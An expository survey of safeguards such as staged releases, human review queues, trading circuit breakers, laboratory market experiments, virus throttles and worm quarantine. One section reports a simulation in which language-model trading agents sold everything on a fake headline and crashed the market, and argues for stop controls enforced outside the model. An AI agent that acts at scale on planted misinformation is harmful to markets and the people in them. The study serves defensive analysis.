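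Delay is dangerous when the release is an urgent security fix. Li and colleagues note that Apple's App Store offers a phased release on a fixed seven-day schedule. Suppose attackers are breaking into 1,000 machines a day in a fleet of 100,000. The operator releases the fix to 1, 10 and then 50 percent of the machines, waiting two days at each stage, before releasing it to the rest. Attackers break into 1,980 machines in the first stage, 1,800 in the second and 1,000 in the third, a total of 4,780.

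Releasing the fix to everyone at once would prevent these break-ins, but a bad fix could disable all 100,000 machines instead of the first 1,000. If a disabled machine is as harmful as one that attackers have entered, staging is worthwhile only when the fix has more than about a 5 percent chance of being bad. With one-hour stages, attackers would enter only about 100 machines during the delay, and that threshold would fall to about 0.1 percent. Shortening the stages is therefore usually better than skipping them.

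Short stages, however, miss harms that develop slowly. If a new version gradually uses up memory and crashes a server after four days, it passes three one-hour stages, and most of the servers later crash at about the same time. A version that performs badly only under heavy load passes if the trial takes place at night. Faults can also go undetected because the two groups share equipment. If the new version overloads a database that both use, both slow down and the comparison shows no difference.

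Some harms never appear in the measurements. Google's calculation leaves out incidents such as data leaks, and a version that leaks customer records might answer every request quickly and correctly. Medical researchers face the same problem with side effects. When a trial has found no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

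Measuring more things would catch more of these harms but also cause more false alarms. If engineers track 12 independent measurements and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 46 percent of good releases will trigger at least one. Google recommends choosing the few measurements that best reflect problems for users, perhaps no more than a dozen, and warns that operators may ignore or disable a noisy check.

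### Human review

A reviewer who needs two minutes per case can handle 30 an hour, but a manager who sends 28 or 29 will create long delays. Cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a queue forms whenever several come close together, and a busy reviewer has little spare time to clear it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check the output of AI. If ρ is the load (the fraction of time the reviewer is busy), s is the average review time and c² measures how much review times vary, the average wait before the review starts is

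ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s.

In the simplest queue, cases arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Then c² is 1, and a case takes s/(1 − ρ) on average, including both the wait and the review. The last column of the table shows what happens if a single fault sends 60 extra cases at once while ordinary cases keep arriving.

| Load | Cases an hour | Average wait plus review | Time to clear 60 extra cases |
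|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 15 | 4 minutes | 4 hours |
| 90 percent | 27 | 20 minutes | 20 hours |
| 95 percent | 28.5 | 40 minutes | 40 hours |

Increasing arrivals from 27 to 28.5 cases an hour doubles the average time. The extra cases add two hours of work, which the reviewer can do only when ordinary cases leave time free. At 95 percent load, that is 3 minutes an hour.

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but faults can make them arrive together. When a data supplier changes a format or a sensor type fails in cold weather, every copy of the system produces low-confidence results and requests human review at the same moment. During a power cut in San Francisco, for example, Waymo's driverless taxis sent its remote staff a surge of confirmation requests. An operator who plans for the average number of cases will have too few reviewers during such surges, when review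 matters most.

Adding AI can lengthen a queue even if it saves work. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes a person an hour. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but the reviewer misses errors in 15 percent of drafts, and those errors require much more work later. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the variation rises sharply. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. AI shortens the wait only when people would be busy more than about 76 percent of the time without it.

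When cases queue for review, each minute spent on one delays all those behind it, so a reviewer who wants to limit the total cost will skip more cases as the queue grows. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that when risky drafts become more common, the probability of error at which a draft is worth checking can rise from about 11 percent to 33 percent. A draft with a 25 percent chance of being wrong, which would have been checked before, would then go unchecked. These figures come from a model with assumed costs, but patent offices provide evidence that time pressure weakens review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

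Hiring more reviewers may not keep up with the work for long. Naito shows that if the amount of work grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed number of reviewers, the work eventually exceeds their capacity. At 30 percent annual growth, doubling a fixed staff delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Work can also jump suddenly, as it did when the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito proposes estimating the work each application requires from features such as the number of claims and pages, capping the total admitted for review, and making the excess wait. In his simulations, which use assumed growth rates, this delays the overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone.

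Any review system therefore needs a rule for what happens when the queue is full. It can hold new cases, refuse them or let them through unchecked. Suppose 40 cases an hour reach a reviewer who can handle 30. If the system holds the excess, 80 cases are waiting after eight hours, and a new arrival waits 2 hours and 40 minutes. If it refuses the excess, it turns away a quarter of all cases, including good ones. If it lets the excess through unchecked and one case in 100 is harmful, a harmful one takes effect about every ten hours.

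Holding a case for review works when it can safely wait, as with a software release or a large payment. Refusing it is better when a late answer is useless and the sender can try again, as with an order at a price that has since changed. Letting cases through unreviewed makes sense only when delay does more harm than the occasional error, as with most emergency calls, and someone should still check those cases afterwards. Elsewhere it is a poor default because the faults that fill the queue also make the unchecked cases more dangerous, and anyone who can flood the queue can switch off the review.

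A system can let cases skip human review without being described as doing so. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) presents a design in which a model refers a case to a person when it cannot narrow its prediction to a single answer. If referrals exceed what the reviewers can handle, the system raises its allowed error rate to refer fewer cases. This keeps the queue short, but it lowers the standard when the model is unsure more often than usual.

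### Why slack erodes

A reviewer at 50 percent load is idle for half the day, which shows on a timesheet, but the benefit of that slack is much harder to see. Suppose a spare reviewer costs $80,000 a year and would prevent a $2 million loss that has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year. The reviewer saves the firm an average of $100,000 a year, so the firm should keep the post. But a manager who cuts it saves $800,000 over ten years and has about a 60 percent chance that the loss never happens in that time, which would make the cut look right.

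*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how such decisions affect an organisation over time. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work. Both pressures move everyday practice toward the limit of safe operation, and crossing it may lead to an accident. Extra layers of protection don't prevent this drift, because when one layer fails the others still work and nobody notices. Whether one department's shortcut is safe then depends on shortcuts it doesn't know about in other departments. Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, after separate decisions about design, cargo, passengers and schedules had each reduced the safety margin.

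His evidence comes largely from accident investigations, which leave out organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a simulation, which shows that the mechanism can work as he described but not how common it is. Hollnagel (2013), another safety researcher, calls the everyday version of the incentive behind the drift the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People and organisations constantly choose between spending time preparing for a task and spending it doing the task, and pressure for output favours the doing.

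Another serious objection to buffers is that they hide faults. A factory with a week's stock of parts can keep running while one of its machines makes defective parts, and nobody has to find out why. Toyota cut its stocks partly for this reason. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improving Quality Just in Time* reports on a study in which lower stocks exposed problems in the production process. Someone still has to know how to fix those problems, and the gain in reliability was 29 percent greater when the company also trained its workers.

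Software buffers can hide problems too. Google's Chubby, a service that other programs use to coordinate their work, failed so rarely that engineers built programs that could not run without it, and those programs failed whenever it did. Google now switches Chubby off deliberately if it has been too reliable, so that engineers discover the dependence during a short, planned outage. Google's *Embracing Risk* recommends exceeding a reliability target only slightly, because the extra effort could have gone into new features or lower costs.

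Rasmussen doubted that wider margins make people safer, because people often use up a new margin. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may go faster. He thought it more promising to make the limits of safe operation visible and let people practise near them. He argued that working close to a known limit may be safer than relying on a large margin that shrinks unpredictably.

These objections are strongest where running out of slack does little harm. When a car factory runs out of parts, the line stops safely, and the late cars are a useful warning. When a hospital runs out of beds or a trading firm runs out of capital, the shortage is already a disaster by the time it serves as a warning. The dispute over pandemics depends on this difference. After a newspaper warned that thin stocks left the United States vulnerable to a pandemic, the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's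 methods, published an essay replying that parts lying around at many sites would do little good in a disruption. That may be true of stock that nobody planned to use in an emergency, but it is a weaker argument against a reserve held for that purpose.

A buffer can absorb faults without hiding them if the operator records each time the system draws on it. For example, a review queue can trigger an alarm when it is half full, and a rate limiter can log every action it delays. The operator can then detect faults sooner. The records also regularly show managers what the slack is for, so they are less likely to cut it by mistake.

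## Theory: how a known halt threshold changes behaviour before it is reached

Exchanges publish the thresholds at which they halt trading, so traders can act before the market reaches them. The magnet effect is the hypothesis that share prices move faster toward a threshold because traders rush to act before trading stops. If the effect is strong, a circuit breaker helps to cause its own halts. Other economic models support the opposite view, that a pause brings buyers back to a falling market.

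### Why a pause can bring buyers back

Greenwald and Stein (1991) make the best-known case for halts in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*. A trader who sends an order in a fast market doesn't know at what price it will execute. A market order takes whatever price is available when it arrives, while a limit order requires the trader to choose the worst acceptable price before seeing what everyone else is doing. Neither lets traders adjust their demand to all the information in the market, so after a very large wave of selling, the price can end up far from the level that would balance supply and demand.

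As a rough calculation, suppose a share is trading at $90 and a fund thinks it is worth $95, give or take $10. By the time the fund's order arrives, it might execute at $80 or at $100. In a standard model of a cautious investor, order size is proportional to the expected gain divided by the variance. If the uncertainty about the execution price is independent of the uncertainty about the share's value, it doubles the variance from 100 to 200, and the fund halves its order. If every buyer does the same, the price must fall twice as far below $95 to attract the same amount of buying.

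During a halt, orders accumulate, and the exchange can match them at a single price when trading resumes. Buyers have time to arrive and a better idea of what they will pay. In *Stock market circuit breakers*, a 2012 review for the British government, Subrahmanyam describes a further argument, that halts give investors who trade with borrowed money time to meet margin calls (brokers' demands for more collateral), so fewer forced sales push the price down.

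This case assumes that the fall comes from a burst of selling and not from news that the shares are worth less. It also assumes that willing buyers exist, that uncertainty about the execution price keeps them away, and that the pause gives them information they lacked. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, add that the model doesn't distinguish traders who respond early from those who respond late. Greenwald and Stein did acknowledge the criticism that the existence of halts might make large declines feed on themselves, according to Du, Liu and Rhee (2005) in *An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect*.

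*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares falling share markets with bank runs. Investors who don't need cash sell because they expect others to sell and want to get out first. A sufficiently tight halt threshold can prevent such a run, but only under some economic conditions. Under others, the halt leaves investors worse off. Which applies depends on how likely investors are to run short of cash now and later, which a regulator may not know.

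### Why traders may hurry

Investors who are rushing to sell before each other can start trying to sell before the halt instead. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) presents a model in which traders bring their orders forward when they fear that a halt will shut them out. They would do better to wait, and their haste makes prices more variable.

Suppose an investor needs to sell 1,000 shares today and plans to sell 100 at a time. Each batch lowers the price by 0.1 percent, and the price recovers before the next one. When the price is 0.8 percent above the halt threshold, the investor decides not to risk being unable to sell during a halt and sells all the shares at once. The sale lowers the price by 1 percent and triggers the halt. No news about the company has arrived, and the original plan would have kept the price well above the threshold.

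This argument holds only if traders would lose something by waiting until tomorrow, since otherwise they have no reason to rush to trade before a halt. The market must also have too few buyers to absorb the early sales without a noticeable fall in price.

Subrahmanyam argued in 1997 that an investor with private information who might normally place one large order would place smaller ones if a large order could trip the breaker. Dealers then cannot tell informed traders from ordinary ones by order size, so they charge more to handle small orders, which mostly come from the public.

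### How a halt moves prices in a market that works well

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) find a magnet effect without assuming that anyone is forced to sell. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) works through an example with a single share that pays out one sum at the end of the day. News moves the expected payout, with a daily volatility of 3 percent. Two groups of investors trade the share and lend to each other. The optimists, whose forecasts are correct, start with 90 percent of the wealth. The pessimists expect growth to be 2 percentage points a day lower. The optimists therefore borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares, and the pessimists sell short, meaning they sell borrowed shares. If the price falls 5 percent below its opening level, the market closes for the rest of the day.

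Without a halt rule, the price S is an average of the prices that each group alone would set, weighted by the groups' shares of total wealth, w:

1/S = w(optimists)/S(optimists) + w(pessimists)/S(pessimists).

A halt changes who sets the price. An optimist who still owes money when the market closes can't sell if bad news follows, and might be unable to repay. The model's investors refuse any risk of ruin, so the optimists must pay off all their loans and the pessimists must close their short positions by the time trading stops. With nobody borrowing, lending or selling short, each investor's whole wealth has to be in shares. The optimists accept this readily, but the pessimists accept it only at a price that looks fair to them, so the pessimists set the price at the halt, however little of the wealth they own.

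Suppose the halt comes a quarter of the way through the day, when the news so far points to a payout of $100. The optimists value the share at about $100, while the pessimists, who expect slower growth over the remaining three-quarters of the day, value it at about $98.50. The optimists still own roughly four-fifths of the wealth, so without the halt rule the price would be about $99.70. With the rule it is $98.50, or 1.2 percent lower. If only a quarter of the day remains, the two groups have less to disagree about, and the rule lowers the price by at most 0.3 percent.

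Volatility rises because, as the threshold approaches, the price has to fall from the average valuation to the pessimists' valuation, in addition to any fall that the news justifies. In the early halt, volatility reaches 6 percent at the threshold, compared with about 3 percent without the rule, so each 1 percent of bad news lowers the price by about 2 percent. The optimists expect this, and because more volatile shares are riskier to hold with borrowed money, they begin selling before the halt. The price then has to fall until they no longer want to sell more. The effect is larger when the pessimists own less of the wealth at the start, because the price then has further to fall.

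This produces the magnet effect. Suppose the price is 2 percent above the threshold with a quarter of the day left. If it moves as a simple random walk with a daily volatility of 3 percent, it has about an 18 percent chance of touching the threshold. At 4.5 percent volatility, the chance is about 37 percent. Chen and colleagues warn that an exchange that plans its first circuit breaker using price records from before the breaker existed will underestimate how often the breaker will fire and may set the threshold too tight.

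Whether the halt calms the market also depends on how volatility is measured. In the model, a halt makes very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices rarer, simply because trading stops, but moderately large gaps become more common and prices typically vary more from moment to moment. A regulator worried about a single catastrophic fall and a dealer who has to quote prices all day could therefore disagree about whether the rule helps.

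The size of the effect depends heavily on the closure lasting for the rest of the day. Major US halts last 15 minutes at the first threshold. Over 15 minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, growth that is 2 points a day slower makes a difference of less than 0.1 percent, so by the same reasoning a short halt would lower the price very little. Investors in the example also refuse to hold any debt through a closure, which is extreme because real investors carry borrowed positions overnight. Chen and colleagues report that their results hold when they relax the assumption that nobody defaults, but the example is still better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

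Chen and colleagues find that a circuit breaker can make investors as a whole better or worse off, depending on why they trade. If they trade mainly to share risk, a halt does harm by leaving risk with people who would have paid to pass it on. If they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs, a halt can help by stopping those trades. In the 2017 draft, investors with wrong forecasts lose money on average by trading, so closing the market early leaves them with a larger share of the wealth.

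The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the market. In Greenwald and Stein's model, orders execute at unpredictable prices, and a pause can fix this. Chen and colleagues deliberately assume a market with no flaws for a halt to fix, which lets them measure the harm a halt does but leaves out its main benefit. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that halts look better in models that include realistic features such as unequal information. Chen and colleagues reply that unequal information matters less for the whole stock market than for a single company's shares, so their results should apply best to market-wide halts.

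The case for halts is therefore strongest when a price moves for no good reason, as when the trading firm's program mistook cents for dollars, and weakest when the price is responding to real news. The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1989 that price limits may only delay the discovery of the true price. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, similarly argue that regulators must weigh the appeal of simple, transparent halt rules against the drawback of keeping news out of prices during a halt.

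### Fixed, discretionary and hidden thresholds

A fixed threshold should at least reflect how much prices normally move. If daily volatility is 3 percent and prices follow a simple random walk, a 5 percent threshold will halt trading on about one day in ten. At half that volatility, it will halt trading about once every five years. Real markets have more extreme days than a random walk, but the comparison shows why one percentage can't suit every market. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen told Vereckey that China should set wider thresholds than the United States because its prices are more volatile. China dropped its 5 percent breaker after four days in January 2016.

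Chen also advises against relying on price alone and suggests looking for direct signs of disorderly trading. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that a halt triggered by volatility reduces the magnet effect. Ananth Madhavan proposed in 1992 that an exchange switch from continuous trading to periodic auctions, rather than stop completely, when the gap between buying and selling prices grows too wide. Prices would then keep carrying information.

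Officials could instead decide each halt. Subrahmanyam argues that they can consider why a price is falling, while a mechanical rule responds only to the size of the fall. Their decisions are also harder to predict, which weakens the magnet effect. He concedes that investors may distrust halts that seem arbitrary. That distrust has some basis, since Zechman finds in *Why can't I trade?* that halts in individual US shares reflect the preferences of the exchanges' constituents as well as the exchanges' stated aims. Discretion is also slow, so in a market where programs can move prices sharply within seconds, it can only supplement an automatic rule.

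An exchange could combine the speed of a rule with the unpredictability of discretion by drawing a secret threshold at random each day. Suppose traders know only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between a 5 and a 10 percent fall. After a 5 percent fall, the next 0.1 percent has a 2 percent chance of triggering the halt. After a 9 percent fall without a halt, the chance is 10 percent, and after 9.9 percent the halt is certain. The rush to trade before a halt would therefore mostly move towards the 10 percent mark. To keep the chance constant at every step, the exchange would need a distribution with no upper limit, which would let some crashes go very deep before the halt. A secret threshold also gives up part of the benefit that the presidential task force on the 1987 crash saw in halts, because investors can't plan around a rule they don't know.

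### One market or all linked markets

If only one market halts, traders can go elsewhere. Moser (1990) points out that a halt in stock-index futures also disrupts the normal link between futures prices and share prices. Halting linked markets together partly solves the problem, but in Subrahmanyam's 1994 model, traders move from a large market to a smaller one before a halt even when it will cover both. Prices then become less variable in the large market and more variable in the smaller one.

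Coordination also makes a false trip more harmful, because one mistaken trade could stop every market at once. Subrahmanyam therefore recommends that a coordinated halt should require large price moves on more than one exchange. This works like two-out-of-three voting between sensors and has the same weakness. If programs on every exchange act on the same bad data, prices will move on all of them and trigger the halt anyway. No exchange can coordinate with every alternative open to investors, which include foreign markets, private trading venues and shares in similar companies. A local halt may still be useful, because *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) finds that halting one share in a falling market can keep poor trading conditions from spreading to others.

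### Beyond markets

The magnet effect can occur outside finance, but only if people or programs can roughly locate a threshold, can detect when it is near, and would lose something if the halt came before they acted. Acting early must also push the system closer to the threshold. A conveyor belt meets none of these conditions, and neither does a classifier that inspects parts one at a time, which behaves the same just below its error limit as far from it. Even simulated traders may not anticipate a halt. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates traders who follow set rules. In its simulation, a halt prevents large price swings because fewer mistaken and panic orders reach the market.

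The customers of an automated service can meet all the conditions. Suppose 50 customers share a computing service that stops accepting jobs when 1,000 are waiting. Each customer normally sends 10 jobs an hour, and everyone can see the length of the queue. When it reaches 800, half the customers send their next hour's jobs early. The 250 extra jobs fill the queue and the service stops accepting jobs, although it might have kept up with the normal flow. A separate limit for each customer would remove most of the reason to hurry, because nobody could use up another customer's share.

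Other firms' software can also react to a threshold, even without fear. A programmer might write a rule to sell before a halt, or a model trained on past trades might learn to sell earlier near the threshold because late sellers got worse results. Such programs could rush to sell in milliseconds rather than the minutes people would take, leaving the operator less time to respond.

A threshold can also hold people back, as with the informed investors who split their orders. Someone whose own action could trigger the halt has a reason to stay just below the threshold, while someone too small to affect it has more reason to hurry. If a plant loses a day's output with every shutdown, for example, its crew might learn to run the pressure just under the trip point. Shutdowns would then be rare even though the plant had almost no margin left, so the operator needs to record both how often the system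 crosses the threshold and how long it spends close to it.

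## Laboratory and simulation tests of halts and rate limits

Trading records can't show what a halted market would have done without the halt. In a laboratory, researchers can run the same market with and without the halt, and they know what the shares are really worth. They can study computer networks similarly, by releasing a worm on isolated machines or in a simulation and changing one defence at a time.

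### Halts in laboratory markets

In *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) ran nine markets with eight traders each. Nearly all of the traders were master's students at Georgia Tech. Three markets had no halts. In another three, a large price move could suspend trading for 30 seconds, and in the last three it could close the market for the rest of the three-minute trading period. Participants traded certificates that paid an uncertain dividend at the end of each of three periods and then expired. At the start of the second period, two traders in each market received private information that narrowed the range of the remaining dividends.

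After a trade more than 5 percent away from a reference price, an experimenter drew a card to decide whether to halt trading. The chance of a halt was 50 percent, or 90 percent if the trade was at least 10 percent away.

Neither kind of halt had a significant effect on how far prices strayed from the certificates' expected value, but with only three markets per rule, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. Unequal information mattered much more, with an average gap of 21 percent in the period when two traders knew more than the rest, compared with 6 and 11 percent in the other two periods. The last price of the second period was consistent with the private information in 17 of 18 cases without halts, 14 of 18 with temporary halts and 12 of 18 with closures. Chance alone would produce differences that large about one time in nine, so closures may well have slowed the spread of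 information.

Dividing the total time the markets were open by the total number of trades gives about one trade every 32 seconds under each of the three rules. Averaging across periods instead makes closures seem to hurry people, with a trade every 23 seconds in the markets that could close, compared with about every 32 seconds under the other two rules. This average exaggerates the rush because a closure always comes right after a trade, so a market that closes after one trade at ten seconds counts as very fast even if nobody hurried.

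The same calculation does show a rush in the period with private information, when trades came every 28 seconds with closures and every 42 seconds without halts. This fits the theory that traders hurry before a halt only if they would lose something by waiting, because the two informed traders would lose their advantage once everyone had the information. Ackert and colleagues found that the uninformed traders sped up too.

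The traders' own accounts are consistent with this. One trader who faced closures "tried to get that first trade in ASAP". None of those who faced 30-second halts said the halts made them trade sooner, and several said a halt gave them time to think.

The same three researchers later tested whether halts help when nobody knows if anyone has private information. *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty About the Presence of Informed Agents* (2005) reports that traders seemed to assume wrongly that others knew something, which pushed prices away from their true value. The halts gave traders more time but no new information, and did nothing to prevent the mispricing.

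Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, varied what people could learn during a pause. They had 80 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, play a selling game in groups of four. Each player began a round with one share and could sell it at any time. The first to sell received 8 points, the next 6, then 4, then 2. The round ended at a random moment, after 32 seconds on average. Half the rounds ended well, and each remaining share was then worth 20 points. In the other half, everyone who still had a share had to sell it at the falling prices. Every four seconds, all four players saw the same signal about which ending was coming.

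If nobody sells early, a share is worth 12.5 points on average at the start, because it has an even chance of paying 20 points or selling for an average of 5. Selling immediately brings 8. The players as a group would therefore do best by waiting, but each has a reason to sell before the others if the news turns bad. Magnani and Munro calculate that the first sale should come when the probability of a bad ending reaches 67 to 80 percent. In the games without a breaker, it came at about 58 percent when the signals were good and 52 percent when they were poor.

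In two of the four treatments, a circuit breaker froze trading for ten seconds if a second player tried to sell within three seconds of the first. Two more signals arrived during the freeze. The signals were right 67.5 percent of the time in some sessions and 53 percent in others.

| | Good signals | Poor signals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both signals during a freeze are right | 46 percent | 28 percent |
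| Effect of the breaker on the first sale | No significant change | About 3 seconds earlier |
| Effect on the players' total payoff, as a share of the maximum | Up 6.7 points | Down 5.6 points |

The payoffs cover only rounds that ended well, because selling early did not reduce the group's earnings in the others. In the second half of the experiment, the benefit with good signals remained, but the rush and the loss with poor signals were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The evidence that a pause helps informed players is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms uninformed ones. The benefit to informed players supports Greenwald and Stein's argument for halts, which depends on traders learning something useful while they wait.

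A freeze can also bunch sales together. In one round, more bad signals arrived during the freeze and raised the probability of a forced sale above 95 percent. Two of the three remaining players sold as soon as trading resumed. Without the freeze, they would probably have sold at different times.

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether people rush before a short halt, probably because people have more reason to hurry when a temporary halt might turn out to be final. Ackert and colleagues allowed no halts in the last minute of a period, so trading always resumed. In Magnani and Munro's game, the round had roughly a one-in-four chance of ending during a ten-second freeze, which would leave the player stuck with the share.

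The stakes in both experiments were small, with participants taking home an average of about $30 in one and $17 in the other. Nobody traded with borrowed money, which drives the early selling in Chen and colleagues' model. In Ackert and colleagues' markets, each halt rule fired 37 or 38 times in 54 periods, so traders had far more practice with halts than real investors get. All the traders were people, so neither experiment shows how trading programs that react within milliseconds would behave.

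### Markets of language-model traders

Researchers have begun to replace the students with language models. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position in one stock and showed them a fake headline. All three models sold everything. They did the same when shown the fake press release that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

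Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market with hundreds of traders that copied these decisions. With 400 of them, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each trader sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived within a single decision cycle. When 400 traders followed a model that sells as prices fall, they also deepened a crash the size of the one in May 2010 from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

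The trading pause under the US price bands did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Two controls on the traders' side removed both effects: an automatic order freeze that did not wait for the language model to respond, and fixed loss limits enforced outside the model. These controls worked in all 15 variations of the market that Wang and Saxena tried. Yet none of the 15 published trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that bypasses the model. A halt that waits for the model is delayed by the model's processing time, and it relies on the same judgement that the fake headline has just misled.

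The simulation probably overstates how uniformly real programs would sell. Its traders copied a few measured decisions, while real firms use different instructions and hold different positions. It still isolates the effect of where the stop is placed, because the traders and the headline stayed the same while the controls changed.

Results from human markets may not carry over to language-model traders. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that language models reproduce several patterns from classic experiments with people, such as expecting recent price changes to continue. But changing the models' instructions could make price bubbles much larger or smaller, so a halt that works with one set of instructions might not work with another. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers, as in Ackert and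 colleagues' experiment. Language models were less reliable than people at reaching the price that balances supply and demand. A pause that gives people time to find the right price may therefore help language models less.

### The virus throttle

In *Throttling Viruses*, Williamson (2002) proposed a rate limit that slows only unusual activity. He observed that an infected computer tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, as fast as possible, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, many of them to machines it has contacted recently. He therefore limited the rate of connections to new machines but not to recently contacted ones.

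Twycross and Williamson built the throttle at Hewlett-Packard and described it in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003). It keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines. A connection goes through immediately if the machine is on the list or the list has a free place. Otherwise the request joins a delay queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the oldest request, along with any others for the same machine, and replaces the oldest entry on the list with that machine. If the queue is empty and the list is full, it instead removes the oldest entry, leaving room for one new contact.

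The throttle blocks all further connections when 100 requests are waiting, so it combines a rate limit with a circuit breaker. The rate limit acts immediately and does little harm if applied by mistake, while the growing queue provides the evidence for a complete stop.

A worm that tries n new machines a second adds about n − 1 requests a second to the queue, so the full stop should come after roughly

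100/(n − 1) seconds.

At 20 attempts a second, the calculated stopping time is 5.3 seconds. Twycross and Williamson measured 5.4 seconds, during which five connections got out. Against real worms, the throttle stopped Nimda in a quarter of a second, after one connection, and Slammer in a fiftieth of a second, before any connections got out.

The researchers also released the Nimda worm on an isolated network of 16 machines, repeating each test ten times. Without throttles, the worm infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference to that time. With throttles on three-quarters, the worm reached only about half of the machines in 20 minutes and had not reached all of them after 70. With throttles on every machine, it did not spread. The throttle blocks outgoing connections, so it protects a machine's neighbours rather than the machine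 itself, and an owner who installs it benefits little unless others do too.

Partial use reduced congestion much sooner. Throttles on half of the machines cut the worm's traffic by more than half, and throttles on three-quarters cut it to about a tenth. Worm traffic often does much of the damage, as when Slammer clogged networks.

A throttle slows a fast worm by a larger factor than a slow one. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2004), estimated that Nimda tried about 400 new machines a second, so a limit of one a second would slow it 400-fold and stretch a day's spread to over a year. A worm that tries ten a second would slow only tenfold. In either case, infections would still grow exponentially if the throttle only delayed connections and never blocked them.

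Ordinary users seem to have barely noticed the throttle. Twycross and Williamson received no complaints from the researchers who tried it on their own machines. They also ran recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network through a simulated throttle. Most of the traffic passed without delay, and the throttle never misidentified it as a worm. These early results came from Hewlett-Packard staff testing the company's own invention, so they are weak evidence of how the throttle would affect more unusual users.

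On an infected machine, legitimate connections could get stuck behind the worm's. Williamson told IT World Canada, in *Time to 'throttle' computer viruses*, that if five of 400 requests were legitimate, the first version of the throttle would have delayed those five too. A later version checked the queue and gave some requests priority.

Throttling works because worms and ordinary programs behave differently, which Balthrop and colleagues state as a condition for its effectiveness. A program that sends a newsletter to 20 new machines a second would look like the test worm and lose its connections in about five seconds. A worm that tries two new machines a second would run for 100 seconds before being fully stopped, and one that tries a single new machine a second would never fill the queue.

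The trading firm that mistook cents for dollars could have used a similar throttle on shares it had not traded recently. If its program suddenly sent 200 orders a second for such shares, the queue would fill in half a second. All orders for the five shares the program always bought would still go through.

Failed connections might distinguish worms from healthy programs when connection rates don't. Worms that guess addresses often try machines that don't answer, so later designs count failures instead. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) describes limits that apply only to machines whose connection attempts fail unusually often, so a busy but healthy program can run at full speed. But a worm that carries a list of valid targets would have few failures, and one that spreads slowly among a machine's usual contacts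 would pass both the rate and failure tests.

### Containing worms across the internet

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated how quickly a defence must respond to stop a worm across the whole internet. They modelled a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying ten random addresses a second. They called a defence completely effective if it kept infections to 1 percent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. Because chance makes a worm spread faster early on in some runs, they required the defence to succeed in 95 percent of runs.

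The study compared two defences against a worm. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, while content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. In the ideal case, where every machine takes part, blacklisting had to respond within 20 minutes and content filtering within two hours.

The 20-minute limit follows from the worm's speed. About one in 12,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belongs to a vulnerable machine. At ten tries a second, an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to find one. If the defence blocks each infected machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering allows more time because a single update stops every copy of the worm, whereas blacklisting has to block each infected machine separately.

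Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 tries a second, keeping infections to 10 percent required a response within 3 minutes for blacklisting and 18 minutes for content filtering. At 1,000 tries a second, even content filtering had to act within about 2 minutes. People couldn't meet these limits. After the real Code Red outbreak, it took 16 days to fix the exploited flaw on most machines.

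Partial deployment weakened the defence badly, and how badly depended on which networks took part. With a two-hour response, the Code Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when three-quarters of customer networks had content filters at their edges. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept that share below 5 percent, because most traffic passes through a few large providers.

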